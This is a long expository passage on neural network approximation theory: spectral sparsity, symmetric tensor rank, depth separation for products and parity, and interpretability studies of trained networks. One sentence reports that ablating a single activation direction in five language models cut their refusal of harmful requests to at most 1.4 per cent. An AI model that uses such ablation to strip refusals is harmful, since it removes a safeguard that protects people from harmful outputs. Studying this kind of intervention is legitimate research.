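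The target in this theorem is not hard for every method. Yehudai and Shamir point out that gradient-based training of a single neuron easily learns a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs, at least in the bias-free versions that earlier work had analysed. They aimed their result at theories of very wide networks in which the hidden weights barely move during training. Such a network can only recombine the functions it had at the start.

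### The length of the list and the number of terms used

These theorems set a minimum length for the list of functions we fix in advance, but they don't limit how many of those functions one neuron uses, which can be far fewer. Kamath and colleagues give the 2ⁿ parities of n fair bits as an example. Each parity is a single term of the Walsh basis, but because the parities are orthogonal, r fixed functions capture on average at most a fraction r/2ⁿ of a parity's energy. Approximating every parity to within a mean squared error of 0.1 therefore takes at least 0.9 × 2ⁿ fixed functions, or about 944,000 for 20 bits.

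A list of exponentially many neurons with closely spaced directions and biases would also give every ReLU neuron of bounded size a short description, because each neuron would be close to one entry. But the entries would not be orthogonal, so the list would not define a spectrum. Finding the right entry would also amount to finding the neuron's direction.

### How much depends on large weights

The theorem also requires large weights or, equivalently, high accuracy. A ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias has a mean square of 0.5, of which degrees 0, 1 and 2 contribute 0.159, 0.25 and 0.080. A polynomial of degree 2 therefore leaves an error of 0.011, which is below 1/50. For d inputs, the same (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 Hermite functions of degree 2 or less achieve this error whatever the direction of the weight vector. With 1,000 inputs that is 501,501 functions, which is many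 but far fewer than exponential growth in d would give.

Multiplying the weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by d³ multiplies its output by d³ and the mean squared error of any approximation by d⁶. The theorem is therefore equivalent to one about neurons with weight vectors of length 1 and a permitted error of 1/(50d⁶), which is about one part in 150 million for 12 inputs. Approximating the unbiased ReLU this closely takes a polynomial with degree of order d⁴, because the function's energy above degree k falls only as k^(−3/2). The theorem does not show that a fixed basis must fail at the modest accuracy that many applications require.

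Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, locate the change from polynomial to exponential more precisely. The inputs are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, the fixed functions are random ReLU neurons, and the targets are functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance between inputs. For a ReLU neuron, L is the length of its weight vector. Let ε be the permitted root-mean-square error. If L/ε stays constant as d grows, the number of random neurons needed for any such target is at most polynomial in d, with an exponent of order (L/ε)². The number needed becomes exponential in d once L/ε reaches the order of √d. The hard targets in their proof are sine waves along single directions, which are also ridge functions.

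### Fixed functions against adjustable neurons

A network can adjust its hidden neurons to the target. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured how much this helps for a wider class of targets. Write the target as a combination of waves, with amplitude f̂(ω) at the frequency vector ω, and let

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

This number is large if the function has much of its amplitude at high frequencies. Barron's class contains the functions with C_f at most C. For every function in it, there is a network with one hidden layer of n S-shaped neurons whose mean squared error on a bounded region is at most a constant times C²/n. But for any n fixed functions, some function in the class has a mean squared error of at least a constant times (C/d)² × n^(−2/d), whatever coefficients we use to combine the fixed functions.

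We double n to halve the first bound and multiply n by 2^(d/2) to halve the second. That factor is 64 for 12 inputs and about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs.

For the upper bound, Barron writes the target as an average over infinitely many neurons, whose weights follow a distribution that depends on the target. Averaging n neurons drawn at random from that distribution gives an error of order 1/n. The lower bound uses the same counting argument as the parity example. On average, n fixed functions capture at most half the energy of 2n orthonormal functions, so at least one of the 2n has half or more of its energy outside the span of the fixed functions. Barron applies this to low-frequency cosine waves, which are very numerous in high dimensions.

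This comparison is between rates, but the constants matter at realistic sizes. With Barron's constants and 12 inputs, the guarantee for neurons drops below the limit for fixed functions only after more than a hundred million terms, although neurons may well be better long before that. C can also grow exponentially with d. For functions of bits, Barron bounds C by πd times the sum of the absolute values of the Walsh coefficients. He notes that for majority this sum grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits. It is 2 for three bits and 18.25 for 11. This bound therefore does not guarantee a small network for majority, although one threshold unit computes it exactly.

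### Bases that adapt to the data

Some bases are less arbitrary than the Walsh or Hermite basis because they come from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that typically measures the similarity of two inputs. A function e is an eigenfunction of the kernel if averaging k(x, x′)e(x′) over the inputs x′ gives a constant times e(x), and that constant is its eigenvalue. Rizzi and colleagues describe how these eigenfunctions form an orthonormal basis under the input distribution. The calculation uses only the kernel and the input distribution, so two tasks that share both have the same eigenbasis even if the functions to be learned differ.

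Many kernels have nearly the same eigenfunctions, so the choice among them hardly matters. According to *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025), the eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel are close to Hermite polynomials along the principal axes of the data, and depend on the data only through its covariance. The paper proves this for Gaussian data as the kernel becomes wide, and finds a good match in four combinations of kernel and dataset. The formula for ridge functions implies that such a basis suits only neurons whose directions lie close to a principal axis.

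If all inputs have the same variance, no axes are preferred. Rizzi and colleagues note that about dᵐ eigenfunctions of degree m then share a single eigenvalue. Any rotation among them gives an equally valid eigenbasis, so the kernel does not single out the one that suits a given neuron.

The result is different when the kernel comes from a trained network. Ma, Guo and Fattahi (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent*, trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and expanded their outputs in two bases. In a randomly generated orthonormal basis, the five largest coefficients stayed between −0.04 and 0.06 throughout training. The second basis consisted of the eigenvectors of the conjugate kernel after training, which compares two images by the network's last hidden activations. In this basis, the top five coefficients carried more energy and rose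 almost steadily until they levelled off. This follows partly from the network's structure, because its output is a weighted sum of those activations. The second basis is also not chosen in advance, and neither would be one estimated from the function's gradients.

### Sparse in which basis?

Any single nonzero function has just one nonzero coefficient in some orthonormal basis, because we can scale the function to unit length and make it the first member of the basis. Calling a function sparse therefore means little without naming the basis and explaining how it was chosen. Even with two ordinary ways of writing functions of bits, the same function can be sparse in one and dense in the other.

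Let yᵢ be 1 when bit i is on and 0 when it is off, so that xᵢ = 2yᵢ − 1. Parity, a single Walsh term, becomes a product of n brackets (2yᵢ − 1). For three bits, multiplying out gives

x₁x₂x₃ = 8y₁y₂y₃ − 4(y₁y₂ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₃) + 2(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) − 1,

and for n bits there are 2ⁿ terms. The all-bits-on function (AND with outputs 1 and 0) is the reverse case, with 2ⁿ Walsh coefficients but only the single term y₁y₂⋯yₙ here.

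The products of 0/1 inputs are not orthonormal on fair bits: y₁ has a mean square of 1/2, and its inner product with y₂ is 1/4. The squared coefficients of three-bit parity in the formula above add up to 125, although the function's mean square is 1. Energy shares and the effective number therefore make no sense for these coefficients, and we can only count them. But the reversal does not depend on this defect. Another basis, which is orthonormal on fair bits, has one function for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, equal to 2^(n/2) on that input and 0 elsewhere.

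| Terms | All-bits-on function | Parity | Orthonormal on fair bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh functions | 2ⁿ | 1 | Yes |
| Products of 0/1 inputs | 1 | 2ⁿ | No |
| One function per possible input | 1 | 2ⁿ | Yes |

A similar reversal appears in measurements on trained networks. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. Xu found the directions in which recent training steps had moved the weights most. Xu then pushed the weights slightly further along each direction and recorded how strongly the hidden activations responded to each pair of numbers a and b. For multiplication, Xu averaged this response over all pairs with the same product and took the Fourier transform of the 97 averages. For the top direction, the strongest frequency held only 5.4 per cent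 of the power, while an even spread would give each frequency 2.1 per cent.

Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 96. For example, 25 = 5² and 28 = 5³ modulo 97, and their product, 21, is 5⁵. When Xu grouped the pairs by the sum of their discrete logarithms, the strongest frequency held 32 per cent of the power, 5.9 times as much as before. Averaged over the top three directions, the improvement was 2.7 times. The product determines the sum of the logarithms, so apart from pairs whose product is zero, the groups are the same as before and their averages are only reordered. For a network trained on addition, switching to discrete logarithms cut the concentration to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its previous value.

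These figures describe how hidden activations respond to a small change in the weights, so they are only indirect evidence about the spectrum of the network's output. Even in the better basis, about two thirds of the power lies at other frequencies. Xu also knew from algebra which basis to try. For a² + b² modulo 97, Xu tried five bases, and the strongest frequency did not stand out in any of them, with a share of about 10 to 15 per cent. Waves suited to addition and waves suited to multiplication together explained 4 per cent of the variation in the response, and adding products of the two kinds raised this to 16 per cent.

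## How can a function with one coefficient need many neurons?

For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the product x₁x₂x₃ is a member of the Hermite basis, so it has only one nonzero coefficient, which is 1. But an ordinary hidden neuron computes a function of a weighted sum of its inputs rather than multiplying them. A network with one hidden layer must therefore build the product out of such functions, and the number of neurons it needs has little to do with the number of coefficients.

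### Products as sums of powers

Suppose each hidden neuron cubes its weighted sum. Four such neurons are enough for x₁x₂x₃, because

24x₁x₂x₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³.

Each cube also contains terms such as x₁³ and x₁²x₂, but the signs make these all cancel. The product x₁x₂x₃ has coefficient 6 in the first cube and −6 in each of the other three, which are subtracted, so the total is 24.

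Three cubes are not enough to produce x₁x₂x₃. Suppose x₁x₂x₃ were a linear combination of the cubes of three weighted sums L₁, L₂ and L₃. Differentiating with respect to x₁ turns the product into x₂x₃ and each cube into a multiple of the corresponding square, so x₂x₃ would be a combination of L₁², L₂² and L₃². So would x₁x₃ and x₁x₂, by the same argument. These three products are linearly independent, and three squares span at most three dimensions, so each square would also be a combination of the products. This is impossible because any non-zero weight in L₁ puts the square of an input into L₁², and none of the products contains such a square.

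The symmetric rank of a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree k is the smallest number of k-th powers of weighted sums that add up to it, with any coefficient on each power. For x₁x₂x₃ it is 4. *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials* (Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita, 2011) gives the symmetric rank of every product of powers of inputs. The rule is to leave out the smallest exponent, add 1 to each of the others and multiply the results. In a product of n different inputs every exponent is 1, so the rank is 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 512 for ten inputs and 524,288 for twenty. The identity above shows the general pattern, which uses the n-th powers of x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± xₙ for all choices of signs, each multiplied by the product of its signs.

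That theorem allows complex numbers as weights, and networks normally have real ones. The restriction can matter. For x₁²x₂² the rule gives 3, but with real weights the smallest number is 4, as in

12x₁²x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)⁴ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴ − 2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴.

*On the Real Rank of Monomials* (Carlini, Kummer and colleagues, 2016) proves that a monomial's real and complex ranks are equal if and only if its smallest exponent is 1. Every exponent is 1 in the product of n different inputs, so the product's rank is 2ⁿ⁻¹ over the real numbers too.

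A typical polynomial of degree 10 in ten inputs has a complex rank of 9,238, about 18 times that of the product of those inputs. But it also has 92,378 coefficients, so it needs about one power for every ten coefficients, while the product needs 512 powers for its single coefficient.

### How the width of a network limits the rank

Neurons that compute exact powers are unusual, but the count also applies to other activation functions. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases, neuron j has an incoming weight vector uⱼ, which we assume for now has length 1, and an output weight aⱼ. We already have the Hermite coefficients of a single neuron, and the network's coefficients are the sum of its neurons' coefficients, weighted by the aⱼ.

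Take the network's coefficients of degree k, multiply the one on the basis function with degrees b₁, …, b_d by √(b₁! ⋯ b_d!), and arrange the results in an array with k indices. The entry at position (i₁, …, iₖ) belongs to the basis function that uses the inputs i₁, …, iₖ, so the order of the indices makes no difference. An array with this property is a symmetric tensor. The factor √(b₁! ⋯ b_d!) cancels the same factor in the single-neuron formula, which leaves

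Tₖ = √(k!) × gₖ × Σⱼ aⱼ uⱼ^⊗k,

where gₖ is again the amount of degree k in the activation function and u^⊗k is the tensor whose entry at (i₁, …, iₖ) is the product of the weights u at those positions. It corresponds to the polynomial (u·x)ᵏ. The degree-k part of the spectrum is therefore a sum of m powers of single directions, and its symmetric rank is at most m. This holds at every degree, so the largest rank at any degree is a lower bound on the number of hidden neurons.

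A single neuron's tensor has rank 1 or 0 at each degree, even when every entry is non-zero. For x₁x₂x₃, the tensor T₃ has a 1 in the six positions that list the inputs 1, 2 and 3 in some order. These six entries are copies of one coefficient, but the tensor has rank 4, so no network with three hidden neurons can compute this function exactly, whatever their activation function.

Sparsity counts the non-zero entries of the coefficient tensor, while width limits its rank. Both mismatches between spectra and networks come from this difference. The table compares sparsity and width for functions of 12 inputs, where u gives all the inputs equal weight.

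| Function | Non-zero coefficients | Symmetric rank |
|---|---|---|
| h₃(u·x) | 364 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 4 |
| h₁₂(u·x) | 1,352,078 | 1 |
| x₁x₂⋯x₁₂ | 1 | 2,048 |

Matrices show a weaker form of this effect. A matrix full of ones has rank 1, and the identity matrix has full rank although most of its entries are zero. But a single coefficient gives a rank of at most 2 at degree 2 and at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ at degree k, so it requires very many neurons only when its degree is high. Rotating the input axes can make a diffuse spectrum sparse, as it did for the 12-input neuron. It doesn't change the symmetric rank, so the product of 12 inputs needs just as many neurons in any choice of axes.

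A low rank doesn't mean that the neurons are easy to find. In *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, Mondelli and Montanari (2018) studied data generated by networks with d Gaussian inputs, random weights and a cubic polynomial activation function. A network that fits this data perfectly exists by construction. But assuming a conjecture about how hard it is to decompose a tensor into rank-one terms, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the output appreciably better than by always guessing its average when the number of neurons lies well between d^(3/2) and d². This holds even for algorithms given exact averages over the data, which include every low-degree coefficient.

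### What biases change

A second derivation of the formula covers biases and weight vectors of any length. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, review Stein's lemma, which implies that for Gaussian inputs each entry of Tₖ is the average of the corresponding k-th partial derivative of the function. Each time we differentiate a neuron σ(w·x + b) with respect to an input, we get that input's weight as a factor, so k derivatives give a product of k weights times the k-th derivative of σ. After averaging, the neuron still contributes a multiple of w^⊗k, so the rank of Tₖ is still at most the number of neurons.

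The multiple now differs from neuron to neuron and can be zero. For ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1, Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, found that at degree k ≥ 2 it involves the Hermite polynomial of degree k − 2, evaluated at the bias. At degree 4 that polynomial is proportional to b² − 1, so neurons with a bias of 1 or −1 contribute nothing to T₄. Two consecutive Hermite polynomials are never zero at the same point, so a neuron missing at one degree appears at the next. Awasthi and colleagues use this to recover the neurons from the tensors of several degrees. The rank at a single degree can still be much smaller than the width.

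At degree 3 the multiple is zero when the bias is zero, so a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases cannot approximate x₁x₂x₃, however wide it is. This also follows directly from ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The network's output is a linear function plus a function that stays the same when all inputs change sign, and x₁x₂x₃ is orthogonal to both. The mean squared error is therefore at least 1, the same as always outputting 0. With biases, several ReLU neurons with the same direction and different biases can approximate a cube, and four such groups can approximate the product.

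### Does the bound survive approximation?

Networks rarely have to be exact, and symmetric rank can drop when we allow small errors. The polynomial x₁²x₂ has rank 3, but

[(x₁ + εx₂)³ − x₁³]/(3ε) = x₁²x₂ + εx₁x₂² + ε²x₂³/3,

and the last two terms vanish as ε goes to zero. So two cubes come as close as we like, at the price of two nearly parallel neurons with huge output weights of opposite sign. The number of powers needed in the limit is called the border rank. If the border rank of a product were small, the exponential bound would say little about real networks.

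Arranging the coefficients differently rules this out. Four inputs form six pairs, which label the rows and columns of a 6 × 6 grid. Each cell contains the element of T₄ whose indices are the row's pair followed by the column's pair. For x₁x₂x₃x₄, a cell contains 1 if its row and column together use every input once, and 0 otherwise. Every row and every column then has exactly one 1, so the grid is a matrix of rank 6. For a single neuron, each cell is a constant times the product of two weights from the row and two from the column, so the grid has rank 1. Five neurons can therefore only produce a grid of rank 5 or less. Matrix rank cannot increase in a limit, although symmetric rank can, so a limit of such grids also has rank 5 or less.

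The grid also gives a lower bound on the error. A matrix of rank m differs from the grid of the product by at least 6 − m in total squared difference. The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃x₄ fills six cells, so an error in it counts six times in this total, and an error in any other coefficient counts fewer times. The mean squared error is therefore at least (6 − m)/6.

For n inputs, we label the rows with the subsets that contain half of the inputs (rounded down) and the columns with subsets of the complementary size. Let N be the number of rows. The same calculation shows that a network with one hidden layer of m neurons has a mean squared error of at least

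1 − m/N

on the product of n Gaussian inputs, whose mean square is 1. The activation function doesn't matter, and neither do the sizes of the weights and biases. For 20 inputs N is 184,756, so an error of 0.1 requires more than 166,000 neurons. This is about a third of the symmetric rank, and it still grows exponentially.

### One hidden layer or many

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) counts the neurons needed to multiply n inputs when the activation function is smooth, such as the logistic function or tanh. It requires the network's Taylor expansion around the origin to agree with x₁x₂⋯xₙ in every term up to degree n. This is weaker than equality, but rescaling turns it into an accurate approximation on any bounded region. If we multiply all incoming weights by a small number λ and all output weights by 1/λⁿ, the product term stays the same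 while the terms of higher degree shrink. The number of neurons does not change, but the output weights grow by a factor of 1/λⁿ, which is 10²⁰ for 20 inputs and λ = 0.1.

For two inputs, four neurons suffice:

x₁x₂ ≈ [σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(−x₁ + x₂)]/(4σ″(0)).

For n inputs, Lin and colleagues use one neuron for each of the 2ⁿ ways of putting signs in front of the inputs, and they prove that no smaller hidden layer is enough. This number is twice the symmetric rank because the lower-degree terms must also cancel. The first and third neurons above would be enough if σ were the squaring function. A general σ also has a linear term, which the other two neurons cancel.

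The proof that 2ⁿ neurons are necessary uses the network's derivatives with respect to each subset of the inputs. Each subset S gives a list of m numbers, one for each of the m neurons, and a neuron's number is the product of its incoming weights from the inputs in S. If one of these lists were a linear combination of the others, the Taylor conditions would make one product of inputs a linear combination of other such products, which is impossible. The 2ⁿ lists are therefore linearly independent, and because each has length m, m must be at least 2ⁿ.

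This argument assumes that the neurons have no individual biases and that the Taylor coefficients of σ up to degree n are all non-zero. The second assumption excludes tanh, whose even coefficients vanish. Since tanh z = z − z³/3 + …, the four weighted sums in the identity for cubes give

x₁x₂x₃ ≈ −[tanh(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − tanh(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) − tanh(x₁ − x₂ + x₃) − tanh(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)]/8

for small inputs, with four neurons where the theorem would require eight. Biases could bring similar savings, but at most by a factor of two. The terms of degree n still have to add up to the product, and that takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ neurons whatever the biases are.

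Adding layers reduces the number of neurons far more. Lin and colleagues arrange the two-input gates in a binary tree that multiplies neighbouring inputs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. For n inputs, the tree has n − 1 gates of four neurons each. Multiplying 32 numbers takes 124 neurons in five hidden layers, compared with 2³², or about 4.3 billion, in one hidden layer.

Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, replaced the Taylor condition with uniform approximation, which requires the network to come within any chosen error of the product at every point of a box. The minimum for one hidden layer is again 2ⁿ neurons if the Taylor coefficients up to degree 2n are non-zero. If only the n-th coefficient is known to be non-zero, their lower bound falls to N, the number of rows in the grid above.

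Rolnick and Tegmark also studied networks of intermediate depth. With 16 inputs and two hidden layers, the first layer can multiply four groups of four inputs using 4 × 16 neurons, and the second can multiply the four results using another 16. The total is 80 neurons, compared with 65,536 in one layer and 60 in the full tree of four layers, so adding the second layer gives most of the saving. They conjecture that with n inputs and k hidden layers the number of neurons must grow exponentially in n^(1/k), but they prove only that this many are enough.

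To test the conjecture, they trained networks of various depths and widths to multiply 20 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The widths at which training succeeded fell with depth roughly as predicted, for both tanh and ReLU neurons. Under this distribution, however, the product has 2²⁰ non-zero coefficients instead of one, with an effective number of about 13,700. This is because each input has mean 1, so the orthonormal basis uses √3(xᵢ − 1). The theorems on uniform approximation apply to the product whatever the input distribution, because they don't refer to one.

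Results like these do not carry over to every kind of network. Borsoi and colleagues describe networks whose units multiply their inputs, where almost every function that a deep network computes needs an exponentially larger shallow one. This does not hold for deep convolutional networks with ReLU activations, because a region of positive volume in their space of weights gives functions that small shallow networks can also compute.

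### The same polynomial on bits

If the inputs are fair bits coded as +1 and −1, the product x₁x₂⋯xₙ is parity. It still has one coefficient, now in the Walsh basis, and the same degree as before. But on bits the product depends only on the sum of the inputs, because the sum determines how many of them are −1. This isn't true of numbers in general, since 1 and 3 have the same sum as 2 and 2 but a different product. For two bits, (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂, so one squaring neuron and a constant are enough, whereas Gaussian inputs need two squares. The lower bounds above rely on the network also being correct at inputs other than ±1.

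Take four bits and let s be their sum. As s goes through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, parity alternates between +1 and −1, starting and ending at +1. A zigzag line through these five points has four straight pieces, and we can build it from four ReLU neurons in one hidden layer:

parity = 1 − ReLU(s + 4) + 2ReLU(s + 2) − 2ReLU(s) + 2ReLU(s − 2).

At s = −4 all four neurons output 0 and the result is 1. The first neuron then gives the line a slope of −1, so the result falls to 1 − 2 = −1 at s = −2. There the second neuron changes the slope to +1. The third changes it back to −1 at s = 0, and the fourth changes it to +1 again at s = 2. At s = 4 the result is 1 − 8 + 12 − 8 + 4 = 1.

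For n bits, the same construction takes n ReLU neurons, all with the same direction and with weights no larger than 2. Parity is therefore a ridge function on the set of bit strings, although no single threshold unit can compute it for two or more bits. A single neuron with a cosine activation function can compute it, because parity equals cos(π(n − s)/2).

A deep network can also compute parity two bits at a time. XOR gives the parity of two bits, so a tree of XOR gates gives the parity of any number of bits. The lecture notes *Artifical Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) build each gate from three threshold units, for a total of 3(n − 1) neurons when n is a power of two. The notes contrast this with a single hidden layer of 2ⁿ neurons, one for each possible input. Such a layer can compute any function of n bits, but parity does not need that many neurons.

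Which parity network is more compact depends on whether we count neurons or connections. For 16 bits, the ReLU network has 16 hidden neurons and the tree has 45 neurons. But each ReLU neuron is connected to all 16 bits, so the ReLU network has 272 connections, including those to the output, while the tree has 90.

When the bits are coded as 0 and 1, their product is the all-bits-on function, and the relation between coefficients and neurons is reversed. The table lists the three cases for 20 inputs.

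| Inputs to x₁x₂⋯x₂₀ | Non-zero coefficients | Neurons in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussians | 1 | More than 166,000 for a mean squared error of 0.1 |
| Fair bits, coded ±1 | 1 | 20 ReLU neurons, or one cosine neuron, suffice |
| Fair bits, coded 0 and 1 | 1,048,576 | One ReLU neuron suffices |

A network with five hidden layers of smooth neurons can compute the first row's product on any bounded region with only 76 neurons. That network, the wide one and both parity networks all compute functions with one coefficient, so the coefficient count doesn't reflect the inputs, depth or activation function that make their sizes so different.

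## Do trained networks that compute spectrally sparse functions have simple internals?

Parity on bits has one nonzero Walsh coefficient, and a designer can compute it with one layer of ReLU neurons, a tree of gates or a single cosine neuron. These designs show only that such networks are possible. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the outputs more accurate, so it could end at a similar design or at something much less orderly. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out which.

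### Thirty networks that compute parity

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks on parity. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Each network had six hidden units and gates that controlled how much of its old value each unit kept. The networks read sequences of six bits, coded as 0 and 1, and after every bit they had to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The correct answer at each step is a single Walsh function of the bits. All 30 networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. The paper does not compute spectra, but networks that are right on all 64 sequences make decisions with the same one-coefficient spectrum.

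He, Wu and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer. They used an interchange intervention, which takes two three-bit beginnings, the base and the donor, and a three-bit continuation. The network reads the base and the donor separately. The experimenter takes the hidden state from the base, replaces the values of the chosen units with their values from the donor, and lets the network read the continuation. The intervention succeeds if the final answer is correct for the donor followed by the continuation. For example, with base 110, donor 100 and continuation 010, the unaltered network would answer "odd", and a successful intervention changes this to "even".

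Eight bases, eight donors and eight continuations give 512 combinations, and six units give 64 possible sets, which is few enough to compute every set's success rate exactly. A set counted as carrying the parity if its success rate exceeded 0.9. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

The threshold is less strict than it looks, because in half of the combinations the base and the donor have the same parity, and the test succeeds even if the experimenter replaces nothing. If the intervention never fails in those cases, a rate of 0.9 means that it works in 80 per cent of the others. The count also depends on where the threshold is set. In ten networks, the success rate of the best set crossed a threshold during training while accuracy did not change. In one of these, the smallest set shrank from four units to three, although the network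 answered every sequence correctly both before and after.

A single gated unit could hold the parity by keeping its value when the next bit is 0 and switching between two values when the bit is 1. No single unit passed the test in any of the 30 networks, so training did not find the smallest solution. The networks may still be simple, because the test replaces the values of whole units, and a network may store the parity along one direction of its hidden space that has sizeable components on three units. The count would then be three, although the parity occupies a single direction. Counting units has the same weakness as counting coefficients, because the units are also a fixed set of axes.

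### Other systems that behave alike

He, Wu and colleagues ran the same test on language models, using attention heads instead of hidden units. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Base and donor prompts differed in which name they repeated. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that another group had trained identically except for their random seeds. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. At the 0.9 threshold, GPT-2 small needed three of its 144 heads, while each of the other five needed two. At 0.95, even these five varied, with some needing two heads and others three.

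This comparison provides less evidence about spectra than the parity experiment does. The six models agree on nearly all prompts of one kind, but they do not compute the same function over all texts, and nobody knows the spectrum of any of them.

The same paper describes two artificial systems that behave identically in a much stricter sense. The first has four units, and each computes the parity of the other three with occasional random errors. The input is the value of unit 1, coded as ±1, and the output is that unit's value two steps later. Without errors, units 2, 3 and 4 hold x₁x₃x₄, x₁x₂x₄ and x₁x₂x₃ after one step, and unit 1 then multiplies these together. Since x₂, x₃ and x₄ each appear twice, they cancel and the output is x₁. With errors, the output averages 0.155x₁.

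The second system is a chain in which each unit copies its predecessor correctly 69.7 per cent of the time. On average, a copy is 0.394 times the original, and a copy of the copy is 0.394² = 0.155 times the original. Both systems therefore have the same single Walsh coefficient, and for any given input they produce each output with the same probability. Information passes through all the units inside the first system but along a single path inside the second. He, Wu and colleagues measure this difference by integrated information, which is roughly the causal influence a system would lose if it were cut into parts. It is 0.28 bits for the first system and 0 for the second.

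Experiments that set the input and read the output two steps later cannot distinguish these systems, however many are run, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. More generally, for any claim about a mechanism, the paper defines an information distance D as the average evidence per trial, under the best choice of experiments, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error probability of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. For claims about the size of the smallest sufficient set, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap quadruples the minimum average number of trials.

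The rule also worked for larger models. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He, Wu and colleagues tested 223 claims that some set of at most k heads suffices, and established 220 of them with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set suffices took many more interventions, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000. Where they showed both that a set suffices and that no smaller one does, models with equal accuracy again used different numbers of heads. To recall the capital of a country, a model with 1.5 billion parameters uses exactly two heads, while models in the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters use three. Another behaviour, refusing harmful requests, depended on a single direction in the hidden activations. Removing that direction in five models cut their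 refusal rates from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent.

### Networks that multiply permutations

Listing a network's units or heads is not enough to explain how it turns its input into output. Researchers have tried to work out the whole algorithm for one family of small networks from sparse Fourier components, and they have disagreed about the result.

These networks are trained to take two permutations of five objects, a and b, and output ab, the result of applying b and then a. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, S₅. Functions on a group have a counterpart of the Fourier basis, built from the group's representations. A representation assigns a square matrix to every element of the group, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of axes splits all the matrices into the same smaller blocks. After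 scaling, the entries of the irreducible matrices form an orthonormal basis. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of these sizes add up to 120, so there are as many basis functions as permutations. For addition modulo n, the same construction gives the usual Fourier waves.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on this task and analysed one of them in detail. Two representations accounted for almost all the variance in its input weights and 94 per cent of the variance in its output weights. One was the sign, which is +1 for a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The other was the standard representation, which assigns a 4 × 4 matrix to each permutation. Together they contain 17 of the 120 basis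 functions. The neurons also fell into groups, with 7 working with the sign, 119 with the standard representation, and 2 always off.

From this they inferred a three-step algorithm. The network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix of ab, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix of abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing, which happens when c = ab. To test this, they deleted the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard matrix of ab. The loss rose from about two millionths to 7.55, worse than guessing uniformly among the 120 answers. Deleting the parts that matched a and b separately made no difference.

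Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the training with 50 random seeds. The algorithm seemed to fit every network, but the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. Most used two, and some used more. The researchers concluded that studying one network is not enough to know which components another will use, even with the same architecture and task.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's response to one permutation usually took only a few distinct values and was constant on sets of permutations called cosets. One such set contains all permutations that move object 5 to place 1.

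Such a neuron can test whether ab moves object 5 to place 1. This happens exactly when b moves object 5 to some place k and a moves whatever is at k to place 1. Suppose the neuron assigns a different number to each of the five possible values of k, say 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Permutation a adds the number for the place whose object it moves to place 1, and b subtracts the number for the place to which it moves object 5. The sum is zero exactly when the two places are the same. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so detecting those cases requires a second neuron with the opposite signs. The results of such tests for all 25 combinations of object and place identify ab.

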